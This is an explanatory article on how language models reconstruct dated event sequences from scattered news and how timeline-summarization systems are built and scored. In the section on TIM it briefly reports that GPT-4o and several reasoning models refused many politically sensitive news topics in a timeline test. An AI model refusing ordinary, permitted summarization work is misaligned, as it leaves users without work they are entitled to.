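# How language models reconstruct the order and dates of events from scattered evidence, and where they fail

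## What must a model do to turn scattered reports into a dated sequence?

A chronology is an account of events in the order they happened, with dates where dates exist. Historians, accident investigators, doctors and journalists have long made chronologies by hand, and people now also ask large language models to make them. A large language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that answers written requests with more text. It may work from a folder of news articles, a patient's notes or ten years of company email. An AI agent, a language model that carries out long tasks with software tools, often has to build a chronology from notes it wrote earlier in the task.

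A single document rarely contains the whole sequence of events. Finlayson, Cremisini and Ocal point out in *Extracting and Aligning Timelines* that a news story may unfold over days, weeks or years, while each article mainly covers the latest part and reviews the rest in a line or two. A model therefore has to assemble the full sequence from several articles. Computational linguists named and studied the steps this requires well before language models could attempt them all in one go. A small invented example can illustrate each step.

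### Four documents about a fire

Suppose a model receives these documents and the question "What happened, and when?"

- Report A, Thursday 12 March 2026: "A fire broke out at the factory on Tuesday night."
- Report B, Monday 16 March 2026: "The regulator had warned the company three weeks before the fire."
- Report C, Thursday 2 April 2026: "An inspection report released on Monday found that a valve had failed in January."
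- A memo with no date: "The valve was replaced after the inspection."

The event time is when the event happened, and the report date is when somebody wrote or published the description. The technical literature calls the report date the document creation time. The two dates are two days apart for the fire and at least two months apart for the valve failure. A model that uses the report date as the event time will move the valve failure from January to April.

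A model must first find the events. Nouns can name events as well as verbs can, and these four sentences contain six events: the fire, the warning, the valve failure, the release of the inspection report, the replacement of the valve, and the inspection. The last is easy to miss in report C, where "inspection" only modifies another noun. A model that misses it has no event to link the memo to. A model can also make the opposite mistake and count an event that the text doesn't say happened. If report B had continued "that a valve might fail", the word "fail" would name something the regulator feared, and would not be evidence that any valve failed.

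### From words to calendar dates

Temporal expressions are words that denote a time, such as "Tuesday night", "three weeks before the fire", "Monday" and "January". Normalization converts them into calendar dates or intervals. Three of these four need only the report date and a calendar. "Tuesday night" in an article from Thursday 12 March is the night of 10 March, including the early hours of the 11th. "Monday" in report C is 30 March, because "released" refers to the past; "to be released on Monday" would have meant 6 April. "January" is the interval from 1 to 31 January 2026. The report date supplies the missing year, since a journalist who meant January 2025 would have included the year.

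*TimeML* (Pustejovsky, Castaño and colleagues, 2003), which introduced a markup language for time in text, expresses the reasoning behind relative dates as small functions. For "last Thursday", the function takes the document creation time, finds the week it falls in, steps back one week and picks out the Thursday. The arithmetic is simple, but people get it wrong too. A worked example in the *TimeML Annotation Guidelines, Version 1.1* (Saurí, Littman and colleagues, 2004) starts from "Tuesday, January 8th, 2001", but that date was a Monday.

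A report's publication date often supplies what is missing from the dates in its text. In *Reproducing Omitted Temporal Expressions in Japanese News for Retrieval-Augmented Applications*, Yasuda and Ishihara (2026) found 303 expressions with part of the date left out, such as "the 21st" or "last month", in 97 Japanese newspaper articles. They judged that the publication date and nearby words could settle 256 of these, though three of the 256 (1.2%) turned out to depend on a date mentioned earlier in the article. The 1.2% slightly understates how often another date is needed, because the researchers had already set aside the other 47 expressions, including "that day" and "the same day", whose meaning depends on some other date in the text. Even models from 2024 worked out the dates well when the expressions were already marked for them. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 99% right on the newspaper articles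 and 98% on a set of online news, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini got 100% and 97%.

"Three weeks before the fire" is one of the harder cases because its starting point is an event. *A Semantic Parsing Framework for End-to-End Time Normalization* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists event-relative expressions among the constructions that traditional normalization systems handle badly, and proposes having a model write a short program that builds the date out of operators. In the factory case, the program would find the fire, take its date and go back three weeks. Report B does not contain the fire's date, so the model has to get it from report A, which gives 10 March. Subtracting 21 days gives 17 February. Counting back from report B's own date would have given 23 February, which is plausible but wrong. Even the correct answer should be written as "about 17 February", since few people who write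 "three weeks" have counted 21 days.

### Attaching dates and merging mentions

Temporal anchoring means attaching an event to the date or interval at which it happened. It is separate from normalization because a sentence can contain more events than dates. Report C has two temporal expressions and three events. "Monday" dates the release and "January" dates the valve failure, but the inspection has no date of its own. The sentence supports only that the inspection came before the release of its report and, on the natural reading, after the failure it uncovered, which puts it between January and 30 March. A hasty reader puts it on 30 March itself because that is the nearest date in the sentence.

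The model must also decide which mentions describe the same event, a task researchers call event coreference. It has to recognize "the fire" in report B as the fire in report A. If it treats them as two fires, the chronology includes a fire that never happened and the warning can no longer be dated. "The inspection" in the memo is presumably the one behind report C, and "the valve" is presumably the one that failed. These matches are much less certain, because a factory has many valves and receives many inspections, and an undated memo might concern a routine visit in 2024. Any conclusion about the replacement depends on them.

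Systems built for this purpose usually group the documents by topic and then group the event mentions within each topic, according to Finlayson and colleagues. This keeps the number of comparisons manageable, but a one-line memo that names neither the company nor the fire could easily end up in the wrong group, and the system would then never compare the inspection it mentions with the one in report C.

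The model also can't always complete these steps in order. It could not normalize "three weeks before the fire" until it had merged two mentions of the fire and anchored one of them. An error in merging can therefore cause a wrong date two steps away.

With everything in place the chronology looks like this:

| Event | Where it appears | Report date | Event time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve failure | Report C | 2 April | Some time in January |
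| Regulator's warning | Report B | 16 March | About 17 February |
| Fire | Report A | 12 March | Night of 10 March |
| Release of the inspection report | Report C | 2 April | 30 March |
| Inspection | Report C, memo | 2 April, none | After the valve failure, before 30 March |
| Valve replacement | Memo | None | After the inspection |

Readers learned of the fire on 12 March, of the warning on 16 March and of the valve failure on 2 April. The events happened in the reverse order. Journalists report a disaster first and then investigate what led up to it, so the earliest events are often reported last.

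The word "had" in "had warned" and "had failed" signals the reversal. This tense, the past perfect, places an event before the moment under discussion. In *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026) counted such cues in 360 short narratives they had written for a test. The past perfect appeared in 83% of the passages, and a year or a day of the month in only 6%. They chose to use few dates, so news will have more, but the cues are ordinary ones: tense, words like "before" and "until", and intervals like "three weeks later".

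### Why the result is a partial order

The last two events in the table, the inspection and the valve replacement, have no fixed place in the sequence. The inspection may have come before the warning, between the warning and the fire, or after the fire, and the date of the replacement is even less certain. If inspectors visited in early February and the company changed the valve a week later, the factory had a new valve when it burned, but if they visited after the fire, it still had the faulty one. The four documents are compatible with both possibilities, and the difference would matter a great deal to a court or an insurer.

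A total order ranks every pair of events. A partial order ranks some pairs and leaves others open, subject to the rule that if one event precedes another, and that other precedes a third, the first precedes the third. Six events make fifteen pairs. The documents settle ten of them and leave five open:

- the inspection and the warning
- the inspection and the fire
- the replacement and the warning
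- the replacement and the fire
- the replacement and the release of the inspection report

If no two events happened at the same time, nine complete sequences fit the evidence. A model that answers with a list numbered one to six has picked one of the nine, but the list doesn't show that it made a choice. If the answer format also requires a date on every line, the model can only guess the date of the replacement.

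Real texts normally leave some of the order open like this. In *TLEX*, Ocal, Xie and Finlayson (2024) computed every timeline allowed by human annotations of the events, times and relations in 385 texts. They found 2,541 stretches where more than one order was possible, about one for every fifty words. Some of these must come from the annotators, who marked only a portion of the pairs in the older collections, and some from the texts. Adding documents helps but does not settle every order. Finlayson and colleagues observe that even flawless event coreference would not produce one global order, because some events, like the valve replacement, appear in only one document's timeline and nothing ties them to the rest.

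The relative order of events has to be stored explicitly, even when each event has a date range giving its earliest and latest possible days, with wide ranges representing ignorance. Allen (1983), in *Maintaining Knowledge about Temporal Intervals*, explained why date ranges alone lose information. In the factory case, the range for the inspection runs from January to 30 March, and the range for the replacement starts in January and has no end. Because the two ranges overlap, they don't show that the replacement came after the inspection, which is the only fact the memo contributed.

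The ranges are also ambiguous. "January" in the table means that the valve failed at some moment in the month, not that it took 31 days to fail. But a fire that burned from Tuesday night until Wednesday morning lasted for the whole range. A chronology has to distinguish uncertainty about when an event happened from how long it lasted, even though both can be written as the same date range.

### Allen's thirteen relations

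Allen, a computer scientist then at the University of Rochester, took the interval as the basic unit. Each interval starts before it ends, so two intervals can be related in thirteen ways: the seven below, plus the converses of the first six.

| X … Y | Definition | Example from the case | Converse |
|---|---|---|---|
| before | X ends before Y starts | The warning is before the fire | after |
| meets | X ends exactly when Y starts | 10 March meets 11 March | met by |
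| overlaps | X starts first, Y starts before X ends, and X ends before Y ends | Tuesday night overlaps 11 March | overlapped by |
| starts | Both start together and X ends first | January starts 2026 | started by |
| during | X starts after Y starts and ends before Y ends | The valve failure is during January | contains |
| finishes | Both end together and X starts later | 31 January finishes January | finished by |
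| equal | Same start and same end | The fire in report A equals the fire in report B | equal |

Exactly one of thirteen relations holds between any two time intervals. Sakhawat and colleagues give a way to check that count. The endpoints of two intervals can be compared in four ways (start with start, start with end, end with start, end with end), and each comparison can come out as earlier, the same or later. That makes 81 patterns, but only 13 are possible for intervals that begin before they end.

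What makes the scheme useful is that relations combine. The valve failure is during January. January is before the warning, which came in the middle of February. It follows that the failure is before the warning, and the endpoints show why:

end of failure < end of January < start of warning

The failure came before the warning, and the warning came before the fire, so the failure came before the fire. No document compares the failure with the fire directly. Their order follows from two statements that journalists made in different articles for different reasons. Most of the order in a story can be inferred this way. In the narratives of Sakhawat and colleagues, an average of 89% of the event pairs in a passage follow from two other relations in a single step.

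Other combinations are less informative. If the inspection came after the valve failure, and the valve failure came before the fire, all thirteen relations between the inspection and the fire remain possible. Allen's method handles this by storing the set of relations still possible for each pair of events and shrinking the sets as facts arrive. Of the 169 ways to combine two of the thirteen relations, 97 give a single relation and the other 72 give a set of possible relations.

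Suppose a fifth document says, "Inspectors entered the plant a week after the fire." The possible relations between the inspection and the fire drop from thirteen to one, "after". The valve replacement came after the inspection, so it also came after the fire and the warning. The new sentence settles four of the five undecided pairs and cuts the possible sequences from nine to two. The only remaining question is whether the company replaced the valve before or after the inspection report came out.

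The same reasoning also exposes contradictions. If X meets Y and Y meets Z, then X must be before Z, with Y in the gap. Yet the human annotators of the 360 narratives marked 640 triples in which X meets Y, Y meets Z and X also meets Z, which is impossible. Ocal and colleagues found contradictory marks in 123 of their 385 texts, nearly a third. Even people who read slowly with a manual at hand produce impossible sequences, and it takes a mechanical check to find them. Allen's procedure, which examines intervals three at a time, can miss some contradictions. But when every pair has one definite relation, an exact test is easy. It translates the relations into comparisons of endpoints and looks for a loop in which some moment would have to precede itself.

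### TimeML, a standard notation

TimeML lets annotators apply these notions to ordinary prose. It came out of a six-month workshop within an American research programme on question answering, whose organisers wanted systems that could answer questions such as when Iraq finally pulled out of Kuwait. Pustejovsky and colleagues designed it to support four tasks: anchoring events in time, ordering them relative to one another, interpreting expressions like "last week" whose value depends on context, and reasoning about how long events and their outcomes last.

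The notation has tags for events, temporal expressions and signal words such as "before" and "while", and links that connect them. In report B, an annotator would tag "warned" and "fire" as events, "three weeks" as a duration and "before" as a signal. A temporal link would then run from the warning to the fire, with the relation BEFORE and the duration as its magnitude. Pustejovsky and colleagues similarly analyse "John left 2 days before the attack" as two assertions, one giving the order of the events and the other the time between them. Neither assertion needs a calendar date, so the annotation of report B is complete and correct even if the date of the fire is never known.

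Several other TimeML features address difficulties in the factory case. The document creation time has its own labelled tag, which keeps it distinct from the time of any event in the text. If the context does not supply a missing year, the annotator marks it with XXXX, so "January" becomes XXXX-01. An identity link connects two mentions of the same event. A subordination link ties a feared, planned or denied event to the verb that introduces it, so a regulator's warning that a valve "might fail" does not place a failure on the main timeline. TimeML lacks a direct equivalent for Allen's "overlaps" relation and its converse, as Ocal and colleagues note, though annotators can express both by combining other links.

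ISO published a revised version, ISO-TimeML, as an international standard in *Language resource management* (2012) and confirmed it as current in 2023. A language model answering a question about the fire ordinarily produces none of this markup. It writes "23 February: regulator warns company", and the reader cannot tell from that line which fire the model counted back from, or whether it counted back from a fire at all.

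## How do timeline-summarization systems work, and how well do they score?

A timeline-summarization system takes a topic and a collection of articles with known publication dates, and returns a list of dates with a short summary for each. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Unfolding the Headline* from a timeline of the 2023 banking crisis: "2023-03-12: Regulators shut down the Signature Bank." A topic may have thousands of articles and a timeline only twenty or thirty dates, so the system must also decide which events matter. Qorib, Hu and Ng (2025) point out in *Just What You Desire* that this choice has no single right answer, because readers want different things from a timeline.

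Every entry needs a calendar day, but in the factory case the valve failure, the inspection and the valve replacement have none. A system has to either drop these three events or give them days that no document supports.

### Dates first or events first

Swan and Allan published a method for generating "overview timelines" automatically in 2000, and two designs dominated the next twenty years.

The date-first design picks important dates and then summarizes each one. A program converts the temporal expressions in the articles into calendar dates, counts how often the collection mentions each date, and keeps the most mentioned, on the assumption that journalists refer repeatedly to important days. It then picks sentences about each of those dates. Datewise (Gholipour Ghalandari and Ifrim, 2020) used a trained model to pick the dates and a rule of thumb to pick the sentences, according to *NTS-CoT*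 (Lyu, Yan and colleagues, 2026).

The event-first design groups articles that seem to describe the same event, ranks the groups, and then dates and summarizes the highest-ranked ones. Clust, from the same 2020 paper as Datewise, grouped articles by the words they shared and ranked each group by how often the collection mentioned its date. Qorib and colleagues list five later grouping methods, the last of which uses language models.

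Most of these programs copied sentences out of the articles. Copying stops a program from inventing facts, but the resulting timeline tends to be repetitive and incomplete. The event-first design was also weak because it usually treated an article as a report of one event. In the factory case, Report C is about the release of an inspection report, but it is also the only document that mentions the valve failure. If the program files the whole article under the release, the timeline will omit the valve failure.

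### Scoring a timeline

Researchers score a timeline by comparing it with a reference, usually one that a journalist wrote. Date F1 compares only the dates. Precision is the share of the system's dates that are in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's dates that the system found, and Date F1 is their harmonic mean. That works out to:

Date F1 = 2 × matching dates / (dates in the system's timeline + dates in the reference)

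Suppose a journalist's timeline of the factory story has four entries: the warning on 17 February, the fire on 10 March, the inspection report on 30 March and the factory's closure on 14 April. Five imaginary systems would score as follows.

| The system's timeline | Dates listed | Matches | Date F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates the fire to 11 March, the rest correct | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Leaves the fire out, the rest correct | 3 | 3 | 0.86 |
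| All four correct, plus a true date the journalist left out | 5 | 4 | 0.89 |
| All four correct, plus a date on which nothing happened | 5 | 4 | 0.89 |
| All four dates, with the fire and the warning swapped | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |

Date F1 penalizes a system more for misdating the fire by one day than for leaving it out, even when the fire is the main event. Dating the fire to 1987 would lower the score by the same amount as the one-day error. Yet 11 March is hardly a mistake for a fire that broke out late on the 10th and may have burned past midnight. Date F1 also counts a true date that the journalist left out as an error, just like a false one. Because it ignores the text, a timeline can get full marks even if it puts the fire before the warning.

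Systems can rarely raise their scores by leaving out dates, though. *Who's important?* (Sim, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the system is usually told how many dates the timeline should have. When the system's timeline and the reference have the same number of dates, precision, recall and Date F1 all equal the share of the reference's dates that the system matched. A system told to produce 36 dates will produce 36, even if the evidence for the last few is weak.

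For the text, researchers use ROUGE, which measures how many words (ROUGE-1) or pairs of neighbouring words (ROUGE-2) two texts share. Martschat and Markert adapted it to timelines in 2017, and there are three versions:

- Concatenated ROUGE joins all the summaries on each side and ignores the dates. A system could date every event by its report and lose nothing.
- Agreement ROUGE compares summaries only where the two timelines have the same date.
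- Alignment ROUGE pairs each summary with a reference summary that is close to it in wording and date, and lowers the score as the dates get further apart.

Only the alignment version of ROUGE distinguishes a fire misdated by a day from one misdated by a decade. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, Wu and colleagues' system, CHRONOS, scored 0.351 on the concatenated version of ROUGE-1 but 0.105 on the agreement version. Some of that gap comes from common words that match regardless of date, and some from summaries for dates that aren't in the reference timeline.

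### Where the reference timelines come from

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *TIM*, compiled statistics for the main datasets. The last three columns are averages.

| Dataset | Topics | Reference timelines | Articles per topic | Days covered | Dates per timeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline17 (T17) | 9 | 19 | 508 | 212 | 36 |
| Crisis | 4 | 22 | 2,310 | 343 | 29 |
| Entities | 47 | 47 | 959 | 4,437 | 23 |
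| Open-TLS | 50 | 50 | none supplied | 4,139 | 23 |
| TLS-I (Chinese) | 1,189 | 3,567 | 1,053 | 1,309 | 17 |

T17 and Crisis have been the standard tests for over a decade, but both are small. T17 covers nine news stories from 2005 to 2013, and Crisis covers four. Their creators gathered the articles with Google searches. Born, Bacher and Markert (2020) complain in *Dataset Reproducibility and IR Methods in Timeline Summarization* that nobody can now repeat those searches with the same results. The stories had also been online for years before the language models now tested on them were trained, so a model may produce some of the dates from its training data rather than from the articles.

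Wu and colleagues made Open-TLS, a set of 50 timelines written by journalists at organizations such as the Associated Press and the Guardian. Half are about politics. Open-TLS doesn't include source articles, so the system has to search the web. In their tests, Wu and colleagues limited the search to pages older than the reference timeline, which should keep that timeline out of the results.

A published example, on Apple's greatest announcements, shows how much the score depends on the reference timeline. The reference has seven dates and CHRONOS produced six, five of which match, for a Date F1 of 0.77. CHRONOS lost credit for the iPad because it gave 3 April 2010, when the iPad went on sale, while the reference gives 27 January, when Apple unveiled it. It got credit for 7 September 2016 with an entry about the iPhone 7, although the reference's entry for that day is about the AirPods. It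 also missed the Vision Pro headset, which the reference dates to 5 June 2024, although Apple unveiled it on 5 June 2023. Including the headset with the correct date would have lowered CHRONOS's score to 0.71.

The newer datasets are larger because language models helped to build them. For TLS-I, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o draft timelines of Chinese news stories, and at least five people then reviewed each draft. *ETimeline* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) relied more heavily on models. It used GPT-4's answers to train two small models, one for English and one for Chinese, which then sorted news articles into 600 timelines with 13,878 entries. Each entry is a headline, so a system trained on them can learn when the news came out rather than when the event happened. For example, the sample timeline of the 2022 French presidential election has "First round of 2022 French election in charts" on 11 April,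 but France voted on 10 April.

*TimelineAgent* (2026) instead builds its reference from human annotations of events and times, so each entry is an identified event with a date and can be scored as an event.

### Sorting a fixed collection with a language model

LLM-TLS, which Hu, Moon and Ng published in 2024, kept the event-first design and used a language model for its hardest step. The model writes a short dated summary of each article. For each new summary, a program looks up similar earlier ones and uses the model to check whether they describe the same event. If two summaries match, the program puts them in the same group. It then ranks the groups and takes a sentence from each top-ranked group for the timeline.

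This method handles event coreference by asking a language model whether two summaries describe the same event. The model can recognize that "the blaze" and "the factory fire" are the same event even if the summaries share few words. But it has to read every article and then answer a question about each candidate pair. Zhang, Li and Dou (2026), in *TimelineReasoner*, found that LLM-TLS used about 47 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), compared with 0.7 million for CHRONOS. On the Crisis dataset, Wu and colleagues timed LLM-TLS at 7 hours 12 minutes and CHRONOS at 24 minutes.

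SUnSET, the system of Sim and colleagues, drops the assumption that an article describes one event. Its model lists the main events in each article with an estimated date for each (the article's publication date, if there is nothing better). It then names up to five "stakeholders" per event, meaning people or organizations. A program uses the Wikidata database to merge different names for the same stakeholder, so that "POTUS" and "President of the United States" count as one. It then groups events that have similar wording and share important stakeholders. A stakeholder's importance is a product:

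importance = β × tanh(n / 10) × share × unevenness

Here n is the number of times the stakeholder is mentioned in this topic, and share is the fraction of all its mentions that fall in this topic. Unevenness runs from 0, for a stakeholder mentioned equally often in every topic, to 1, for a stakeholder mentioned in only one. The setting β controls how much weight importance gets relative to similarity of wording. With β at 1, a company with 19 mentions in one topic and none in two others scores 0.96, but with only 3 mentions it would score 0.29. A government agency with 16 mentions in each of the three topics scores 0. In a collection about industrial accidents, the factory's owner would score high and the national safety regulator close to 0, even though the regulator's warning is one of the events that matter most.

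Most of these components decide which events to keep, but the simple step of splitting up the articles also helps. On Crisis, with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, LLM-TLS scored a Date F1 of 0.326, while SUnSET scored 0.354 without stakeholders and 0.389 with them. Sim and colleagues suggest that splitting helps because an important event may get little coverage at the time and then come up again in articles about what followed.

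They also argue that grouping removes invented events, because an event the model made up will form a tiny group and the ranking will discard it. That seems right, but the ranking would also discard a real event that only one document mentions. In the factory case, the regulator's warning appears only in report B and the valve replacement only in the memo.

NTS-CoT, the system of Lyu and colleagues, tries to prevent the model's mistakes instead of filtering them out later. Before it summarizes an article, the model answers five questions: what happened, who was involved, where, on what date and with what result. It then writes the summary with both the article and its own answers in view. Another part of the system chooses the dates by combining the two older designs. It builds a graph in which each article links its publication date to the dates it mentions, and it groups the summaries into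 events much as LLM-TLS does. A date's score is

score = α × (links pointing to the date) + (1 − α) × (summaries in the date's event group)

with α set to 0.5. Every article also links its publication date to itself, which gives days of coverage some weight of their own. Finally, the model looks for causes that connect the summaries in a group and edits the result. In this way "Saleh arrives in the United States" became "Saleh arrives in the United States for medical treatment."

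Lyu and colleagues removed the system's parts one at a time to see which ones mattered, using Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta released in 2024. Removing the question about the date lowered Date F1 on Crisis from 0.305 to 0.275. Removing the causal step didn't change Date F1 on any of the three datasets, which makes sense, since the system has already chosen its dates before that step.

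### Searching for missing events

CHRONOS gathers its own collection in rounds, whereas the systems described so far sort one that somebody else has gathered. It first searches for the topic, and the model generates questions that the results don't answer. Long questions work poorly as searches, so the model splits each one into two or three short queries. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a question about what the government proposed after two banks failed becomes "Government response to Silicon Valley Bank collapse" and a similar query about Signature Bank. The model writes a timeline from each round's results, then merges the timelines at the end, favouring dates that came up in several rounds.

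To give the model examples of good questions, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o write 50 questions for each of many topics. They kept the sets that led to timelines with the highest Date F1 and showed the model those from the most similar topics. On Open-TLS, CHRONOS with GPT-4o scored 0.343, compared with 0.263 for a single search that retrieved the same number of articles. The questions helped only when the model rewrote them as short search queries. Without that step, CHRONOS scored 0.262.

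A more direct approach is to look for missing events in a draft timeline. In *R2A-TLS*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) do this by asking the model where the chain of causes breaks. In a timeline about President Biden and classified documents, the FBI begins an assessment on 9 November 2022 and Biden first addresses the matter on 10 January 2023. Something must have made the matter public in between, so the system searches for that event. Long gaps alone are a poor guide to what is missing, because real events are irregularly spaced. In the six timelines Bao and colleagues measured, gaps ranged from one day in the banking crisis to 6,877 days, nearly nineteen years, in a history of NBA records.

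Zhang and colleagues built TimelineReasoner around a reasoning model, meaning one trained to write out long intermediate reasoning before it answers. It works in a loop:

1. A helper model splits the retrieved articles into chunks and extracts dated events from each.
2. The reasoning model combines these into an event memory, a list of events with dates, descriptions and the people or organizations involved.
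3. It compares the memory with the draft timeline, looks for missing events and vague dates, and searches for what it needs.
4. It writes the new findings up as a short separate timeline, and an updating step merges this into the draft.
5. A supervisor step checks the draft for thin descriptions, events that are in the memory but not in the draft, and suspicious gaps or clusters of dates. If it finds a problem, it writes a new search plan and the loop repeats.

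With QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba released in 2025, TimelineReasoner scored 0.376 on Open-TLS. It scored 0.360 without the supervisor, 0.339 without the updating step, and 0.154 without the event memory. The last score is below the 0.182 that QwQ-32B got from a single search, so the extra searching lowered the score when there was no event memory. A model that looks for gaps in its draft apparently needs a list of events to check the draft against.

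Retrieving more articles didn't reliably help either system. TimelineReasoner did best overall with 20 articles per search, and its Date F1 fell from 0.376 to 0.351 when the later searches returned 40. CHRONOS improved for the first few rounds of questions and then got worse, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of merging so much material.

None of these methods ensures that a date is matched to the right event. TimelineReasoner's sample event memory dates the "introduction of the iPod" to 10 November 2001 and labels it an announcement, but Apple announced the iPod on 23 October and began selling it on 10 November. In another sample, to verify when Apple announced a computer, the model searches for its "release date".

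### The scores

These are the published Date F1 scores for each system and for two older systems that use no language model. Each CHRONOS score comes from whichever of three models did best in Wu and colleagues' tests.

| System | Model | T17 | Crisis | Open-TLS | Scores from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martschat and Markert (2018) | none | 0.544 | 0.281 | – | Lyu and colleagues |
| SDF (2021) | none | 0.553 | 0.302 | – | Lyu and colleagues |
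| LLM-TLS (2024) | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.543 | 0.326 | – | Wu and colleagues |
| CHRONOS (2025) | best of three | 0.522 | 0.323 | 0.343 | Wu and colleagues |
| SUnSET (2025) | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.576 | 0.389 | – | Sim and colleagues |
| SUnSET (2025) | GPT-4o | 0.590 | 0.381 | – | Sim and colleagues |
| R2A-TLS (2025) | Qwen2.5-72B | – | – | 0.375 | Bao and colleagues |
| NTS-CoT (2026) | Llama3-8B | 0.541 | 0.305 | – | Lyu and colleagues |
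| TimelineReasoner (2026) | QwQ-32B | 0.545 | 0.351 | 0.376 | Zhang and colleagues |
| TimelineReasoner (2026) | DeepSeek-V3.2 | – | – | 0.410 | Zhang and colleagues |

Scores on T17 have improved surprisingly little. The best system with a language model scores less than 0.05 above a 2018 program that copies sentences, and several systems with language models score below SDF, which doesn't use one. Scores on Crisis have improved more, from about 0.30 to 0.39. Language models write far more readable summaries than programs that copy, but Date F1 doesn't measure readability. Language models are also at a disadvantage on ROUGE because, as Lyu and colleagues note, the reference summaries in these datasets are sentences copied from the news.

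A score of 0.590 on T17 means that about 21 of a typical timeline's 36 dates match. On Open-TLS, 0.410 means about nine of 23, if the system also lists 23. The other fourteen could be wrong, or they could be correct dates of events that the journalist didn't choose. Two journalists would also choose differently, so a perfect score isn't a realistic target. Scoring one newspaper's timeline against another's would give a much better target than 1.0, and the data allows this, since T17 has up to five reference timelines per topic and Crisis has four to seven.

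Stronger models probably raise the scores. TimelineReasoner gained 0.034 on Open-TLS when Zhang and colleagues replaced QwQ-32B with DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model from late 2025. CHRONOS gained 0.048 from the same change and reached 0.351. DeepSeek-V3.2 is the newest model in the table, and much stronger ones have come out since, so 0.410 is weak evidence of what the best models could do now. But the system's design has to suit the model. With Qwen2.5-72B, which isn't a reasoning model, TimelineReasoner scored only 0.240, while the much simpler CHRONOS scored 0.332 with the same model.

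Training a model for the task is another way to raise the score. Hu and colleagues trained TIM, a version of Qwen2.5-14B, on the TLS-I timelines. They first gave it both relevant and irrelevant articles so that it would learn what to ignore, then trained it to prefer timelines with high alignment ROUGE over those with low. Training improved the wording of its timelines more than their dates. On 132 new Chinese topics, its alignment ROUGE-1 rose from 0.263 to 0.410, while its Date F1 rose from 0.594 to 0.653.

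The 0.653 is not comparable with the scores on Open-TLS, because GPT-4o drafted the TLS-I references inside the same search-and-summarize framework that Hu and colleagues used for the test. The systems therefore had a good chance of finding the same articles and picking the same dates. Even the untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 0.529. Bigger models did not consistently do better, although Hu and colleagues say they did. The 72-billion-parameter version scored 0.522, slightly below the smallest. Many of the topics were politically sensitive. GPT-4o refused 33 of the 132, and the reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, refused so many that Hu and colleagues could not score those models.

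### One baseline, several scores

Papers often report different scores for the same system. Wu and colleagues report 0.522 for CHRONOS on T17, but Zhang and colleagues got 0.473 with QwQ-32B and 0.382 with Qwen2.5-32B when they ran it themselves. Some of the difference must come from the models, but probably not much. When Zhang and colleagues ran CHRONOS on Open-TLS with both the 32-billion and the 72-billion version of Qwen2.5, the larger one scored only 0.02 higher. The 0.14 drop on T17 with Qwen2.5-32B is about three times the whole improvement on that dataset since 2018, which is too large to count as one of the minor variations that Zhang and colleagues say may come from differences in how they split up the documents.

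The simplest baseline, a single search followed by one request for a timeline, varies even more. It scored 0.182 on Crisis in Wu and colleagues' paper and under 0.07 in Zhang and colleagues' paper. Published scores for LLM-TLS on T17 range from 0.512 to 0.543 across five models.

At least one set of baseline scores appears to have been copied from the wrong model's results. Bao and colleagues report 0.208 for GPT-4o with a single search and 0.205 with rewritten queries, but Wu and colleagues had published those same scores for GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and weaker model. Their scores for GPT-4o were 0.263 and 0.272. The apparent error makes R2A-TLS look better against those two baselines than it should, but it doesn't affect the comparison with CHRONOS, whose row is correct.

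Some comparisons also omit competing systems. Zhang and colleagues report that TimelineReasoner scores 13.4% higher on Open-TLS than CHRONOS, which they treat as the best earlier system. But R2A-TLS had reached 0.375 six months earlier with an ordinary model, about the same as TimelineReasoner's 0.376 with QwQ-32B. Only TimelineReasoner's result with DeepSeek-V3.2 is clearly higher, and none of these papers reports a score for R2A-TLS with that model.

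A gap of 0.02 or 0.03 between two systems from different papers means very little. Comparisons within one paper, where the same people ran the same model with and without a component, are more trustworthy. The most convincing results here come from such comparisons, which show the value of an event memory, short search queries and splitting articles into separate events.

### False statements under correct dates

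None of these scores measures whether an entry is true. Lyu and colleagues had volunteers compare summaries with their source articles. Of 1,500 summaries of single articles, 28.6% contained something the article didn't support. Of 300 summaries that combined several articles about one date, 23.7% left out important information. The paper's default model is the small Llama3-8B-Instruct, and current models would presumably do better, but even a much lower error rate could still produce mistakes in a timeline of twenty or thirty entries.

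One of their examples concerns 12 February 1999, when the United States Senate acquitted President Clinton. NTS-CoT reported the acquittal. LLM-TLS, running on the same small model, got the date right but wrote that the Senate had "voted to convict President Bill Clinton on charges of perjury and obstruction of justice". That entry still counts as correct under date F1, and it earns some ROUGE credit because it shares words like "Senate", "perjury" and "obstruction of justice" with the reference.

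In a wider comparison, three students judged 217 pairs of entries that the two systems had written for the same dates. They found NTS-CoT more faithful to the news 68% of the time and more complete 54% of the time. But the students saw only entries whose dates were in the reference timeline, so the comparison leaves out entries with wrong dates.

Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the dates in a finished timeline depend heavily on the dates the model gave events when it summarized individual articles. NTS-CoT then takes the most common date in each group of summaries. This corrects isolated mistakes, but if most of the articles lead the model to the same wrong date, that date goes into the timeline.

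## At which step do errors enter when events are spread over many documents?

A wrong entry in a finished timeline rarely shows which step failed. If a timeline dates the factory fire to 16 March, the model may have miscalculated "Tuesday night", or it may have treated the fire in report B as a second fire and given it that report's date. If the fire is missing, the model may have missed it or excluded it as irrelevant to the question. Researchers can estimate how much each step contributes to the errors by splitting the work into steps, replacing one step's output with the correct answer, and measuring how much the timeline improves. *TimelineAgent* (October 2026) describes such an experiment.

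### Three kinds of query

The experiment uses a test set called QUEST, which has 96 reference timelines. Each one answers a query.

- An entity query names a person, organization or product, such as Steve Jobs, and asks for the events it was involved in.
- An aspect query asks about one side of a crisis, such as an earthquake's effects on people. The timeline also includes earlier events that led to those effects.
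- A seed-event query starts from one event and asks what followed. QUEST uses political pledges, such as the British Labour Party's promise of free breakfast clubs in every primary school.

The articles for aspect queries contain about 14 relevant events each, and those for entity queries about nine. For seed-event queries, there is only about one relevant event in every four articles.

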